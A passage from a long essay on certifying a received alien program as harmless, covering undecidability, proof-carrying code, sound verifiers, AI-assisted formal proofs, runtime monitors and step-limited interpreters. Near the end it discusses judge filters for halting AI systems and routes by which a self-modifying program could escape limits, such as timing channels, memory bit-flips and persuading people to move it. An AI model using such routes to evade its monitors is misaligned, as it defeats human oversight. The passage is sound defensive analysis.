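4. No algorithm correctly decides, for every program in such a language, whether it ever produces a forbidden output.
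5. Any reliable method of checking that the recipients could use is an algorithm.
6. Whatever method they use will therefore fail on some programs.
7. A hostile and capable sender could have chosen one of those programs.
8. The recipients can certify the program only if they can rule this out, and they cannot.

So no received program can be certified harmless.

| Premise | Kind of claim | Who supports it |
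|---|---|---|
| 1. Unknown sender | Fact about the situation | Hippke and Learned |
| 2. Possibly hostile, more capable sender | Possibility, of unknown likelihood | Hippke and Learned; Turchin |
| 3. Using the message means running it | Fact about the message, if true | Hippke and Learned |
| 4. No general decider | Mathematics | Alfonseca and colleagues; Robinson |
| 5. Reliable methods are algorithms | Thesis about computation | Alfonseca and colleagues, in part |
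| 6. Every method fails somewhere | Logical consequence of 4 and 5 | Follows from the two premises |
| 7. The sender could exploit a failure | Claim about the sender's abilities | Experience in computer security |
| 8. Certification must exclude this | Standard of proof, plus a claim about knowledge | Hippke and Learned, who require certainty |

Only the fourth premise is a theorem. The sixth follows from the fourth and fifth together. A defender of the argument can support the fifth with the Church–Turing thesis, the widely accepted assumption that a Turing machine can compute anything a step-by-step procedure can. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a disciplined person with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. This covers experts who follow rules. Someone might object that mathematical insight goes beyond any rule, but nobody has shown that people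 can judge all programs correctly by insight, and a recipient could hardly rely on such a method without some way to check it.

The likelihood of a hostile sender is much harder to assess. Hippke and Learned think the chance of meeting a malicious civilization first might be very low, though they note that sending a malicious message takes fewer resources than sending battleships. Turchin argues that harmful messages could be common even if hostile civilizations are rare, because some programs might take over their recipients and use them to send more copies. He estimates that a civilization taken over in this way would transmit about ten million times as many signals as a healthy one. If there were one such civilization for every ten million healthy ones, it would send half of all signals.

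This estimate relies heavily on Earth's example, which by Turchin's figures spends about a hundred-millionth of its resources on messages to the stars. It also assumes that such a program would devote much of a civilization's energy to copying itself. No evidence from other civilizations supports either assumption. But if certification demands complete certainty, the argument requires only that a hostile sender be possible, and Turchin gives a reason not to dismiss that possibility.

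### When an adversary picks the program

The best point in the argument is that theorems about the worst case matter more when an adversary chooses the case, since a hostile sender might deliberately write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. People often set such theorems aside because the programs that cause trouble are unusual. CSER makes this point in its reply to Alfonseca and colleagues, arguing that writing such a program takes deliberate effort and that engineers almost never need to worry about whether their programs will halt.

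The difference is easy to see in terms of probability. Let e(P) be 1 if a checker gives the wrong verdict on program P, and 0 if it gives the right one. The chance of a wrong verdict on the program that arrives is

$$\Pr(\text{error})=\sum_P \Pr(P\text{ arrives})\; e(P).$$

The undecidability theorem shows that if the checker always answers, e(P) is 1 for some programs. When ordinary programmers write the programs, these cases may be so improbable that the checker is almost always right. But an adversary who knows of one such case can send it every time. The chance of error is then close to 1, even if the checker is wrong about only one program in a billion. Good results on ordinary software are therefore little reassurance about software an adversary has chosen.

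Alfonseca and colleagues observe that people run billions of programs every day without a formal guarantee of absolute safety, and that nobody can prove that opening a smartphone app won't start a chain of events that ends in nuclear war. We are confident anyway, but they doubt that this practical confidence extends to a superintelligence. It extends even less easily to a program from space. Most of our confidence comes from long experience with similar programs and from knowing that their authors generally want them to work, and recipients of an alien program would have neither that experience nor that knowledge.

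Senders could choose a difficult case without ever seeing our checker, which Cohen's construction requires them to copy into the program. In the earlier example, a program searches for an odd perfect number and produces the forbidden output if it finds one. Suppose the senders know more mathematics than we do and have already found such a number, far beyond the range of our searches. They would know the program is harmful, but we would not. They could do the same with any other question of this kind that they had answered and we had not.

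In the foreword to *Security Engineering*, Schneier draws a distinction that security engineers have long made, between programs that must survive random faults and programs that must survive an intelligent adversary, who makes things fail in the worst way and at the worst time. He calls the second task "programming Satan's computer", a phrase from a paper by the Cambridge computer scientists Anderson and Needham. *Programming Satan's Computer* studies procedures that let computers prove their identity to each other over a network. These procedures involve only about two to five messages, yet researchers routinely find mistakes in well-known ones years after publication.

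One of Anderson and Needham's examples is a three-message procedure that Needham helped to propose in 1978. Researchers had already found one weakness in it when, in 1995, Gavin Lowe described another, which let an attacker relay messages between two honest parties and pass as one of them. This flaw went unreported for 17 years, even though the procedure fits on three lines and the flaw could be fixed by including the parties' names in the messages. Anderson and Needham were writing about systems with honest designers, whereas a hostile sender would also have designed the program under examination.

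Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, warned in a famous lecture, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Bratus, Darley and colleagues (2014) go further in *Beyond Planted Bugs in "Trusting Trust"*, saying that people cannot trust even their own code if it receives arbitrary inputs from the internet. Both warnings apply to a received program, because someone else wrote it and the recipients' own interpreter must take it as input.

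The theorem is about all programs, and the argument applies it to the one that arrived by assuming that an adversary chose that program to defeat the checker. Without this assumption, the recipients could accept that their checker fails on some programs and still think it very unlikely that they had received one of them. But the theorem does not determine how the checker fails. If a checker never approves a harmful program, an adversary who finds its other failures can only get a program rejected or leave the recipients without a verdict.

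The sender could only get a harmful program past such a checker by exploiting a mistake in how the recipients built it or a kind of harm they forgot to forbid. The history of security gives good reason to worry about both, but undecidability does not make either inevitable.

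## The reply that a particular program can still be proved safe

Every checker fails on some programs, but it doesn't follow, as the case against certification holds, that nobody can show a particular program to be harmless. A recipient has only one program to judge and can use any argument that fits it, including one that would be useless for the next message.

Consider a program that keeps a number x in memory:

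1. Set x to 0.
2. Add 2 to x.
3. If x equals 7, produce the forbidden output.
4. Go back to step 2.

This program never stops, and because x keeps growing, it never returns to an earlier configuration, so no trial run could establish that step 3 will never produce the output. A two-line proof can establish this. The value of x starts out even, and adding 2 keeps it even, so x never equals 7.

Programmers call a statement like "x is even" an invariant. Write s for a configuration of the machine, s₀ for the first one, and I(s) for the claim that the invariant holds in s. A proof of harmlessness then needs three facts:

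$$I(s_0), \qquad I(s) \Rightarrow I(\text{next}(s)), \qquad I(s) \Rightarrow s \text{ produces no forbidden output}.$$

None of them refers to how long the program has been running, which is how a finite proof can cover an endless run.

### A checker that never wrongly approves

A specification is an exact statement of what a program must or must not do, against which someone can check it. A sound verifier is a checker that never accepts a program that breaks the specification. It may reject programs that satisfy it. If V is the verifier and S the specification, soundness means

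$$V(P) = \text{accept} \;\Rightarrow\; P \text{ satisfies } S.$$

A verifier is complete if it accepts every program that satisfies S. When S is "never produces the forbidden output", the undecidability theorem shows that no verifier that always finishes can be both sound and complete. But a verifier that always finishes can still be sound. One that rejects every program is an example. A more useful one spends a fixed time, say a year, searching for a proof that the program satisfies S, and rejects the program if it finds none.

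Even a hostile sender who knows exactly how such a verifier works can at most send a program that it rejects. Once the verifier accepts a program, the recipients no longer need to ask whether the sender chose a hard case.

The recipients still have to worry about mistakes in the verifier, kinds of harm they forgot to consider, and whether their interpreter runs the program the way the proof assumes.

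### The price in rejected programs

The program that adds 2 shows how a sound verifier can reject something harmless. Suppose a verifier tracks only the smallest and largest values each number in memory could have. It finds that x is between 0 and infinity, and since that range includes 7, it rejects the program. A verifier that also tracks whether numbers are odd or even would accept it, but would reject some other harmless program whose proof depends on a subtler pattern.

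A sound verifier that always finishes will reject infinitely many harmless programs, however much it is improved. If it rejected only finitely many, a list of those exceptions would make it perfect, which the computability argument rules out. There is also no best verifier, because any such verifier can be improved by making it accept one of the harmless programs it rejects.

Companies that sell virus scanners can't tolerate many false alarms because, as Evans notes, these annoy their customers. The recipients of a message have only one program to examine and no deadline, so they can be much stricter. If they reject the program, they can keep it switched off and try again in ten years with better methods.

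Rejecting a harmless program could still mean a large loss. A well-meaning civilization would write programs for its own purposes, in a style our verifiers might handle badly, and the program we reject might be the only way to open the rest of the message. Senders who foresee this problem can take steps to address it.

### Letting the sender supply the proof

In 1997 the computer scientist George Necula published *Proof-Carrying Code*, a method for running programs from strangers. In an early application, Necula and Peter Lee used it for small programs that sort network traffic inside the core of an operating system, where a mistake could crash the whole machine. It works as follows:

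1. The recipient publishes a safety policy, which lists what a program may do and which rules of logic a proof may use.
2. A mechanical procedure turns the program's code and the policy into a logical formula. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy.
3. The sender proves the formula and attaches the proof to the program.
4. The recipient computes the formula again from the program that actually arrived, and checks that the attached proof really proves it.
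5. If it does, the recipient runs the program, with no need to watch it for breaches of the policy.

Finding a proof can take great ingenuity, but a short program can check one by confirming that each line follows from earlier lines by a permitted rule. The sender therefore finds the proof, and the recipient has to trust only the checker and the procedure that builds the formula to be proved. If someone alters the program on the way, the formula normally changes and the old proof no longer proves it. If the old proof is still valid for the altered program's formula, that program obeys the policy too.

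Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, makes the same point about proofs written by AI. It doesn't matter if a language model produces nonsense, because a small, verified checker will reject any invalid proof. Proofs written by aliens are similar, except that a hostile sender would look for a flaw in the checker, whereas a language model's mistakes are mostly accidental. The recipients can make this harder by writing several checkers independently after the message has arrived, so the sender can't have studied them.

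In Necula's scheme, the recipient announces the policy first and the sender then writes a proof to match. That exchange would take years at best between stars, so the sender has to guess the policy. The sender can use the primer to explain the programming language, which it invented, and the rules of logic. But the recipients shouldn't simply adopt those rules, because a single bad rule can make every statement provable, including "this program is harmless". They would have to show that each rule is valid in a logic they already trust, and then translate the proof into that logic.

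The policy is the hardest part to guess. A sender can't know which outputs the recipients will connect to the program, or which of them they will regard as dangerous. But it could prove something general that many policies would need:

- the program stops within a stated number of steps on every permitted input;
- it never uses more than a stated amount of memory;
- it writes only to the area set aside for its results.

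The recipients would then have to supply only the step from these facts to their own rule.

A later version of the method reduces how much the two sides must agree on. In *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (2001), Andrew Appel pointed out that the program that builds the formula can be large, about 23,000 lines of C in one commercial system, and that a bug in it could let a harmful program through. He proposed defining the machine and the meaning of "safe" directly in ordinary logic, so that the recipient would trust only the logic, a small checker and the description of the machine. This suits strangers well, because a sender can describe an abstract machine in a primer but couldn't anticipate the details of our verification software.

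### A program that depended on the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the points at which a certain function, the zeta function, equals zero. In 2002 Jeffrey Lagarias proved that it is equivalent to a statement about whole numbers. Let σ(n) be the sum of all the divisors of n, including n itself, and let Hₙ be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. The hypothesis is true if and only if, for every n from 1 upwards,

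$$\sigma(n) \le H_n + e^{H_n} \ln H_n .$$

For n = 12, the divisors 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 add up to 28, and the right-hand side is about 28.32, so the inequality holds narrowly.

Suppose that a message contains a program that searches for a number that breaks this rule. In round k, it computes the right-hand side to k decimal places for every n up to k. If σ(n) is larger by more than the possible rounding error, the program produces the forbidden output. Each round rechecks the earlier values of n because rounding can hide a very small violation until the calculation is accurate enough. The program is harmless if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is true.

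While the hypothesis was open, nobody could certify this program, because proving it harmless would have proved the hypothesis. Nobody could prove it harmful either. A sound verifier would have had to reject it, even though most mathematicians expected it to be harmless.

That changed on November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A certificate for the program would now combine this proof with two smaller ones: a computer-checked proof that the hypothesis implies Lagarias's inequality, and a proof that the program computes both sides correctly, including the rounding. The program had always been harmless, but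 it was rejected earlier because no one had yet proved the hypothesis.

The way people checked the proof is also a good model for checking one from space. Lean proofs are written as source code, which can contain malicious instructions, so the Lean and Mathlib communities ran the final checks on an inert export of the proof. They also put the statement of the hypothesis in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, have formal soundness proofs that assume set theory.

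*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that con-leche accepted the 61.6-gigabyte export in only 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. Older copies of con-leche and con-ron gave no verdict because they did not support one of the definitions in the proof, a problem fixed in later versions. Another checker ran out of permitted steps on 5 of the 175,187 modules, but passed them when Sutherland raised the limit. These failures are harmless, since a sound verifier may fail to accept a valid proof.

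Nobody had to understand the proof to check it. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, produced it with the company's AI model Claude. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a human-readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge called it unreadable. Recipients could likewise accept an alien proof that no human could follow, provided they understood exactly what it proved.

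### Programs that set theory cannot settle

The Riemann program might still be proved harmless, but some other programs can never be proved harmless from the usual axioms of mathematics. These axioms, known as ZFC set theory, are enough for almost everything mathematicians do. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. A program could derive every consequence of ZFC, one after another, and produce the forbidden output if it found a contradiction. If ZFC is consistent, this program is harmless, but ZFC cannot prove that it is.

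Such a program can be fairly small. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (2016), by Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson, describes a Turing machine with just under 8,000 states, each roughly one line in the machine's table of rules. On standard assumptions about consistency, the machine runs forever, but ZFC cannot prove that it does. The same paper gives a machine of 5,372 states that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis is false, which is still an open question. Stefan O'Rear later reduced the ZFC machine to 748 states by having it search directly for a contradiction in ZFC. Johannes Riebel reached 745 in 2023, and designers have since got below 650.

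This limits which programs a verifier can accept, but a hostile sender cannot exploit it. A harmful program produces its forbidden output after a finite number of steps, and a record of those steps can be written in ZFC as a proof of harm. So if ZFC can prove neither that a program is harmful nor that it is harmless, the program is harmless. The only effect of the limit is that the verifier rejects more harmless programs.

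The recipients can also use stronger axioms. Mathematicians have studied many additions to ZFC, mostly claims that very large infinite sets exist, and some of these are enough to prove that ZFC is consistent. Mario Carneiro showed in 2019 that Lean's logic can already prove this, so in principle someone could prove in Lean that O'Rear's machine never halts. The same difficulty then arises for a program that searches for contradictions in Lean's logic. Any harmless program can be proved harmless in some system of axioms, but no single system works for all of them.

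Anyone can make a program "provably" harmless by adding its harmlessness as an axiom, so a proof should reassure the recipients only if they have good reason to believe its axioms. They arguably do in the case of O'Rear's machine. The machine is harmless if ZFC is consistent, and recipients who rely on any certificate that uses ZFC are already assuming that it is.

Research on the "busy beaver" problem gives some idea of how small a program can be and still resist proof. Tibor Radó asked in 1962 how long a Turing machine with n states and two symbols can run on an empty tape if it eventually halts. The longest such run is BB(n) steps. Anyone who knows BB(n) can find out whether any such n-state machine halts by running it for that many steps, since a machine still running after that will never halt. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

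Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine in 1989 that halts after 47,176,870 steps. Nobody proved until 2024 that no other five-state machine halts later. There are about 17 trillion of these machines, which an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge reduced to about 181 million by leaving out equivalent ones. The contributors then wrote programs called deciders, each of which recognised one pattern of endless behaviour and left alone any machine it could not settle. The deciders could not settle about a dozen machines, so contributors wrote a separate proof for each. They checked the complete result with the proof checker Coq, since renamed Rocq. No algorithm can settle the halting question for all machines, but people have settled it for every machine of this size by combining sound, incomplete methods with individual proofs.

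At six states the problem becomes far harder. In 2022 Pavel Kropitz found a machine that does halt, but only after more steps than a tower of fifteen 10s, each the exponent of the one below. No trial run could reveal this. Another six-state machine, Antihydra, starts with 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 3/2, rounding down, to get 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. It halts if the odd numbers in the list ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. Odd and even numbers seem to occur about equally often, so halting is extremely unlikely, but when the machine was found in 2024 no known technique could rule it out. The recipients could therefore be unable to certify even a program short enough to fit on a postcard, although there is no evidence that ZFC cannot settle whether Antihydra halts.

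### How far proof reaches in practice

People had proved large programs correct before AI could help. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives the example of CompCert, a realistic C compiler from 2005. But such proofs took a great deal of work. The standard example is seL4, the core of a small operating system. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

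Proving programs safe began to take much less work in 2026. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presented work with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. These libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of random inputs to try to make it crash. Claude turned each test into a claim about every input below a size limit, then proved it. As EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains, the claim is that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on any input under 64 megabytes. The proofs cover 239 such test programs and, according to Anthropic, took a few weeks.

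The size limit still leaves more than 2^500,000,000 possible inputs, too many to test. The guarantee is also limited to a model of a RISC-V computer running Linux, with a single thread of execution and a fixed amount of memory. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) notes that it does not cover faults in real hardware, or problems that arise when a program runs several threads or loads other code as it runs. Claude failed to prove some of its targets.

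Another project, *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), used AI agents to verify the whole core of xv6, a small operating system, down to the bytes of the compiled program.

| Project | Code verified | Lines of proof | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (*AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale*) | 8,700 lines of C | 200,000 | 20 person-years |
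| xv6 (*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*) | 6,657 lines of C and assembly | 1.6 million | 102 days |
| 123 libraries (EconoTimes; OpenNET) | 239 test programs | 180 million | a few weeks |

The projects proved different properties, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The AI-written proofs are much longer relative to the code they cover, but this matters little if only a machine has to read them.

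Some of this work is close to what the recipients of a message would need, because compression is one of the main reasons a message might contain code. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a common compression format, conforms to its published standard. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove memory safety for parts of another decompressor, under stated assumptions about how other code calls them. The attempt exposed a fault in how the decompressor handles empty input. Humans kept control of the specifications, and a proof checker examined the agents' work.

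The recipients would also want a reliable interpreter. Claude wrote one for a subset of Python, with a proof that it follows a formal description of the language. OpenNET reports that it matched the standard Python interpreter on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million random programs, and that the differences were known edge cases. This comparison was needed because the proof could not show that the formal description matched real Python. For an alien language, the recipients could compare their interpreter only against the examples in the primer. But they mainly need to know what the program will do on *their* interpreter, so misunderstanding the language might ruin the program without invalidating the certificate.

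The 123 libraries differ from a received program in that Claude could repair them. OpenNET reports several hundred faults found and fixed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured documents. When a fault made a claim false, Claude could change the code until the claim was true. Recipients could patch an alien program too, but they might not know what it was for, and a change that made the proof succeed could destroy the program's function without anyone noticing.

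Proving something about a program doesn't always require repairing it first. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved security properties of the unmodified code behind the messaging app Signal. This is closer to the situation of someone who has to assess a program without changing it. Their AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that people have to trust.

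Even so, Signal's programmers wanted their code to be correct and published a description of what it should do. The people who wrote xv6 and the 123 libraries weren't trying to defeat analysis either. A sender who was trying could hide every useful invariant in irrelevant calculation, and a sound verifier would then reject the program. A program sent in good faith by a very different civilization might look much the same to us, and none of these projects measured how often its methods would succeed on such code.

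## The reply that a program can be limited without being predicted

Recipients who can't prove anything about a received program can still limit what it can do. Predicting a program means answering a question about its behaviour before it runs, whereas enforcing a rule means arranging things so that the program cannot break the rule, whatever it would otherwise have done. A fuse, for example, cuts the current when it gets too high, without anyone having to forecast which appliance will fail.

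The impossibility theorems are about predicting what a program will do. Evans notes that the result on virus detection "does not preclude strategies that modify suspicious programs". The proof itself uses such a strategy, the shadow copy of the file system, but this would be poor protection because it would also stop ordinary programs from saving their work. Evans suggests that a subtler modification could allow some changes to files and block others. Evans sees no theoretical reason why it could not be perfect, although defining what it should block is the hard part.

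### Watching each step

A runtime monitor watches a program as it runs and blocks any step that a rule forbids. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules such a monitor can enforce. One example is the rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file. It allows every step until the program reads one, and after that it stops the program if the next step would send a message.

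A monitor knows only what has happened so far in the current run, so Schneider finds that it can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

- each run either obeys the rule or breaks it, without any comparison with other runs;
- once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can put this right;
- every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call a rule that some bad thing must never happen a safety property. An example is "the program never produces the forbidden output." A simple monitor can enforce this rule on every program, even though no algorithm can determine which programs would follow it without one.

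"The program eventually gives an answer" fails the third condition, because a program might still answer no matter how long it has been silent. "The output does not depend on a certain secret" fails the first, because checking it requires comparing runs with different values of the secret.

Even a rule that meets all three conditions may be unenforceable if the monitor can't prevent the violation. Schneider's example is a limit on how long a user may have to wait for a shared resource. A monitor can enforce the limit if it is counted in program steps, because no more steps occur once the monitor stops the program. It can't enforce a limit in seconds, because time keeps passing after the program stops.

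A monitor sometimes detects a violation too late to prevent the harm. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) describes a program that signals it has finished with a resource, after which a service lends the resource to another program. If the first program then uses it again, the monitor detects the violation, but the service can no longer take the resource back from either program. Recipients of a message would face the same problem with a picture that people had already seen, so they would have to check any picture before releasing it.

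### Changing the program before it runs

A program rewriter edits a program before it runs, for example by inserting a check before every instruction that writes to a file. Hamlen and colleagues require two things of a rewriter R that enforces a rule S:

$$R(P) \text{ obeys } S \text{ for every program } P, \qquad P \text{ obeys } S \;\Rightarrow\; R(P) \text{ is equivalent to } P.$$

The first condition ensures that every rewritten program is safe, and the second preserves the behavior of programs that were already safe. Neither requires the rewriter to determine whether the original program was safe.

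The best example is a rule protecting a file whose existence must stay secret. A program obeys the rule if it behaves exactly as it would if the file did not exist. No monitor can enforce this in general, because it would have to compare the actual run with how the program would have run without the file. A rewriter can enforce it by changing the instruction that lists a folder's contents so that the list omits the secret file. This stops programs from reacting to the file and does not change the behavior of programs that would have ignored it.

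| Method | A rule it can enforce | A rule it cannot enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Checking before the run | stops within 100 steps | never writes to the part of a disk that starts the computer |
| Runtime monitor | never writes to that part of the disk | behaves as if a secret file did not exist |
| Program rewriting | behaves as if a secret file did not exist | stops on at least one input |

Checking in advance works for the 100-step rule because a program can read at most 100 symbols of input in 100 steps, which leaves finitely many cases to try. Even rewriting cannot enforce the last rule in the table. A rewriter would have to make every program that never stops on any input stop on at least one, without changing where any other program stops. Hamlen and colleagues prove that anyone with such a rewriter could decide which programs stop on at least one input, which no algorithm can do.

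### An interpreter with three limits

The recipients of a message have to write an interpreter anyway, and it is a convenient place for a monitor because it already handles every instruction. Suppose they want a received program to draw one black-and-white picture of 1,000 by 1,000 dots. They give the program 1 gigabyte of memory, part of which is set aside for the picture, and at most 10^12 steps. The interpreter works like this:

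1. Put the program in the memory, fill the rest with zeros, and set a step counter to 0.
2. If the counter has reached 10^12, release a blank picture and finish.
3. Read the next instruction. If it is "stop", release the picture and finish.
4. If the instruction is invalid or refers to anything outside the gigabyte, release a blank picture and finish.
5. Carry out the instruction, add 1 to the counter, and return to step 2.

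No instruction in the language can operate a network, a disk or a screen. Only the interpreter can release the picture, and it does so once.

Several guarantees hold for every possible program, and nobody has to read the sender's code to establish them. The run ends after at most 10^12 steps, and the program never reads or changes anything outside its gigabyte. If each instruction does a small, fixed amount of work and the machine executes 100 million a second, the run takes less than three hours. Without the limit on work per instruction, a single multiplication of two numbers that each filled half the memory could take a very long time.

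The output is limited too. Each of the million dots is either black or white, so the number of possible pictures is 2^1,000,000, and the most information that one run can deliver is

$$\log_2\!\left(2^{1{,}000{,}000}\right) = 1{,}000{,}000 \text{ bits},$$

or 125 kilobytes. This holds however intelligent the program is. A blank picture counts as one of the possibilities, so failed runs add nothing to the total.

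The bound is easy to break by accident. If the picture appears as soon as the program stops, its time of arrival also carries information. A program that could stop at any of 10^12 points could convey almost 40 more bits this way. The recipients can prevent this by always releasing the picture at the same time after the program starts. They also have to count every run, since ten runs with different inputs could deliver ten million bits.

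In this example the program receives no input, and the interpreter gives it no clock or random numbers. The picture therefore depends only on the message and the interpreter's fixed rules, and it is the same every time. It can't include information the program has gathered about its recipients, because the program has no way to gather any. The program also can't draw one picture during a trial and a different one later.

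Like the proofs about single programs, the proof of all this uses an invariant, which is that the interpreter's counter never passes 10^12 and every address lies inside the gigabyte. Because the invariant describes the recipients' interpreter rather than the program, one proof covers every program that could arrive. However, the interpreter also cuts off harmless programs that need more time or memory than it allows. Recipients who get a blank picture can't tell whether the program was faulty, hostile or just slow, although they can raise the limits and try again.

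Similar limits are already in everyday use. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* gives the example of Ethereum, a network that runs strangers' programs and limits the computation in each transaction with a budget called gas.

### Languages in which every program finishes

A step limit interrupts a program from outside, whereas every program in a total language is guaranteed to finish on its own. In *Total Functional Programming*, Turner (2004) proposed a way of programming designed to exclude endless runs.

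The simplest way to build such a language is to restrict repetition. The language allows only bounded loops, which have the form "repeat n times". The interpreter fixes n before the first pass, so nothing inside the loop can extend it. Each function may call only functions defined earlier in the text, which prevents a function from calling itself, directly or through others. The first function can call no others, so it consists of simple instructions and bounded loops and must finish. The second can call only the first, so it must finish too, and the same reasoning covers every later function.

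McConnell's teachable language would need only a few changes. Its arithmetic, comparisons, branching, memory and brackets can stay. The sender would add "repeat" to the primer, with examples such as starting from 0 and adding 2 three times to get 6. The sender would also have to follow the rule about earlier functions. The language must also forbid programs from passing functions as data, because a function that receives itself as input could call itself without using its own name. Recipients could check these rules by reading the program once, since the rules concern only its text.

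Most of the uses McConnell has in mind would still be possible in a total language. A program can calculate a sine from a fixed number of terms, and a decompressor can repeat its work once for each block of data. McConnell's simulation of a planetary system runs forever, which a total language doesn't allow, but the sender could supply a function that computes the next positions from the present ones, and the recipients could call it as often as they liked. Turner's approach allows endless processes by separating finite data from "codata", which may be infinite.

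A total language can't do everything. In particular, it usually can't contain its own interpreter. The argument, which a post to the Haskell mailing list called *on termination* sets out, is close to the proof about halting. Number all the programs in the language, and suppose that one of them, eval(p, x), returns the result of running program number p on input x. Then someone could also write

$$\text{twist}(x) = 1 + \text{eval}(x, x).$$

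This program has a number too, say t. Running it on its own number gives

$$\text{twist}(t) = 1 + \text{eval}(t,t) = 1 + \text{twist}(t),$$

which is impossible if twist(t) is an ordinary number. In a Turing-complete language there is no contradiction, because twist(t) simply never finishes. A total language has no such escape, so eval can't exist in it.

Ding and Zhang recount in *The Normalization Barrier Revisited* that people widely believed this ruled out self-interpreters for a whole family of total languages, in which every program finishes. Then Brown and Palsberg (2016), in *Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier*, built one for a language called F-omega. Their interpreter escapes the contradiction because F-omega's rules about which kinds of value a program may combine exclude the equivalent of twist. Andrej Bauer (2016) showed that a self-interpreter is still impossible for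 a total language when programs are coded as ordinary numbers. A message arrives as a string of bits, which is a number, so no program in a total language for messages could interpret that language's programs in the form in which they arrive.

This is less of a loss than it seems, because a total language can contain an interpreter that takes a step limit, called "fuel", as an extra input. Greg Brown's *A Fuelled Self-Reducer for System T via Primrose* describes one written in the same total language whose expressions it evaluates. This avoids the contradiction because the interpreter may report that it has run out of fuel. A total language can also run programs from a Turing-complete language with a step limit. The picture interpreter above could be a total program, since its main loop repeats at most 10^12 times. A sender therefore gives up very little by using a total language, as long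 as it can state in advance how many steps each calculation might need.

Recipients would still want a step limit of their own, because a program that is guaranteed to finish could still be running after the Sun has burned out. For example, a program could start with x = 1, double it 10 times to get 1,024, and then double it another 1,024 times to get about 10^311. A third loop that repeats x times is still bounded, but no computer could ever complete it.

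### Machines that always halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to AI in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They assume that someone has written a "judge", a function that examines an AI system's input and output and approves or rejects the output. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can determine for every AI system whether the judge would approve all its outputs. They therefore propose to build systems that always halt and to have the judge check each output before it is released. If the judge rejects an output, the system returns a standard answer that the judge is known to accept, much as the picture interpreter releases a blank picture.

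The filter needs a system that halts, because otherwise the judge might never receive anything to examine. Melo and colleagues note that the software around a language model already cuts off its text after a fixed number of steps. But an AI agent calls the model repeatedly in an outer loop, which may have no limit, so they suggest a counter for the whole system.

They also write that guaranteed halting makes a system's other properties decidable. But if the possible inputs are unlimited, some questions about programs remain undecidable even when every program finishes. This problem disappears if the input has a fixed length, as in their example of a neural network, or if the program has a fixed step limit, since it can then read only a limited amount of input. They acknowledge that a decidable question may still have an unwelcome answer, and that the main practical difficulty is defining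 the judge.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* objects that halting makes it possible to check only one fixed machine. An advanced AI might modify itself into a different machine that nobody has checked. This is a good objection to a certificate that depends on having examined the system's code, but it is much weaker against limits enforced from outside. A received program could rewrite all its code within its gigabyte, and the step counter would still stop it at 10^12 steps, because the counter does not depend on the code. The objection would apply again if the program could alter the interpreter or persuade people to move it to a larger machine.

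### What the limits depend on

The guarantees hold only if the interpreter does what its designers intended. Schneider stresses that a program must not be able to interfere with its monitor. If a bug let the received program write outside its gigabyte, the program could keep resetting the step counter and run forever. But the interpreter is short and the recipients write it themselves, so they can design it to be easy to prove correct. Proving the interpreter correct is far easier than finding a proof about a program whose author may have tried to prevent one.

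They must also think of every route by which information or effects could leave the machine. Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages, which works only if the people who write it have identified every way a program can send one, including some buried deep in the system. The arrival time of the picture is one such route, and it is easy to miss because no instruction in the language refers to it.

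The hardware must also behave as the proof assumes. In some memory chips, a program that accesses the same cells rapidly enough can flip bits in neighbouring cells that it has no permission to change. The program might therefore alter the counter even if the interpreter's code were perfect.

Finally, the interpreter limits the size of the picture but not what it means to the people who look at it. The whole of CosmicOS, at two bits per symbol, would fit in a little over half of the picture's million bits. The picture could therefore contain a second primer and a second program, and if the recipients ran that program on an ordinary computer, none of the limits would apply to it.

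## Reading the message without running any of it

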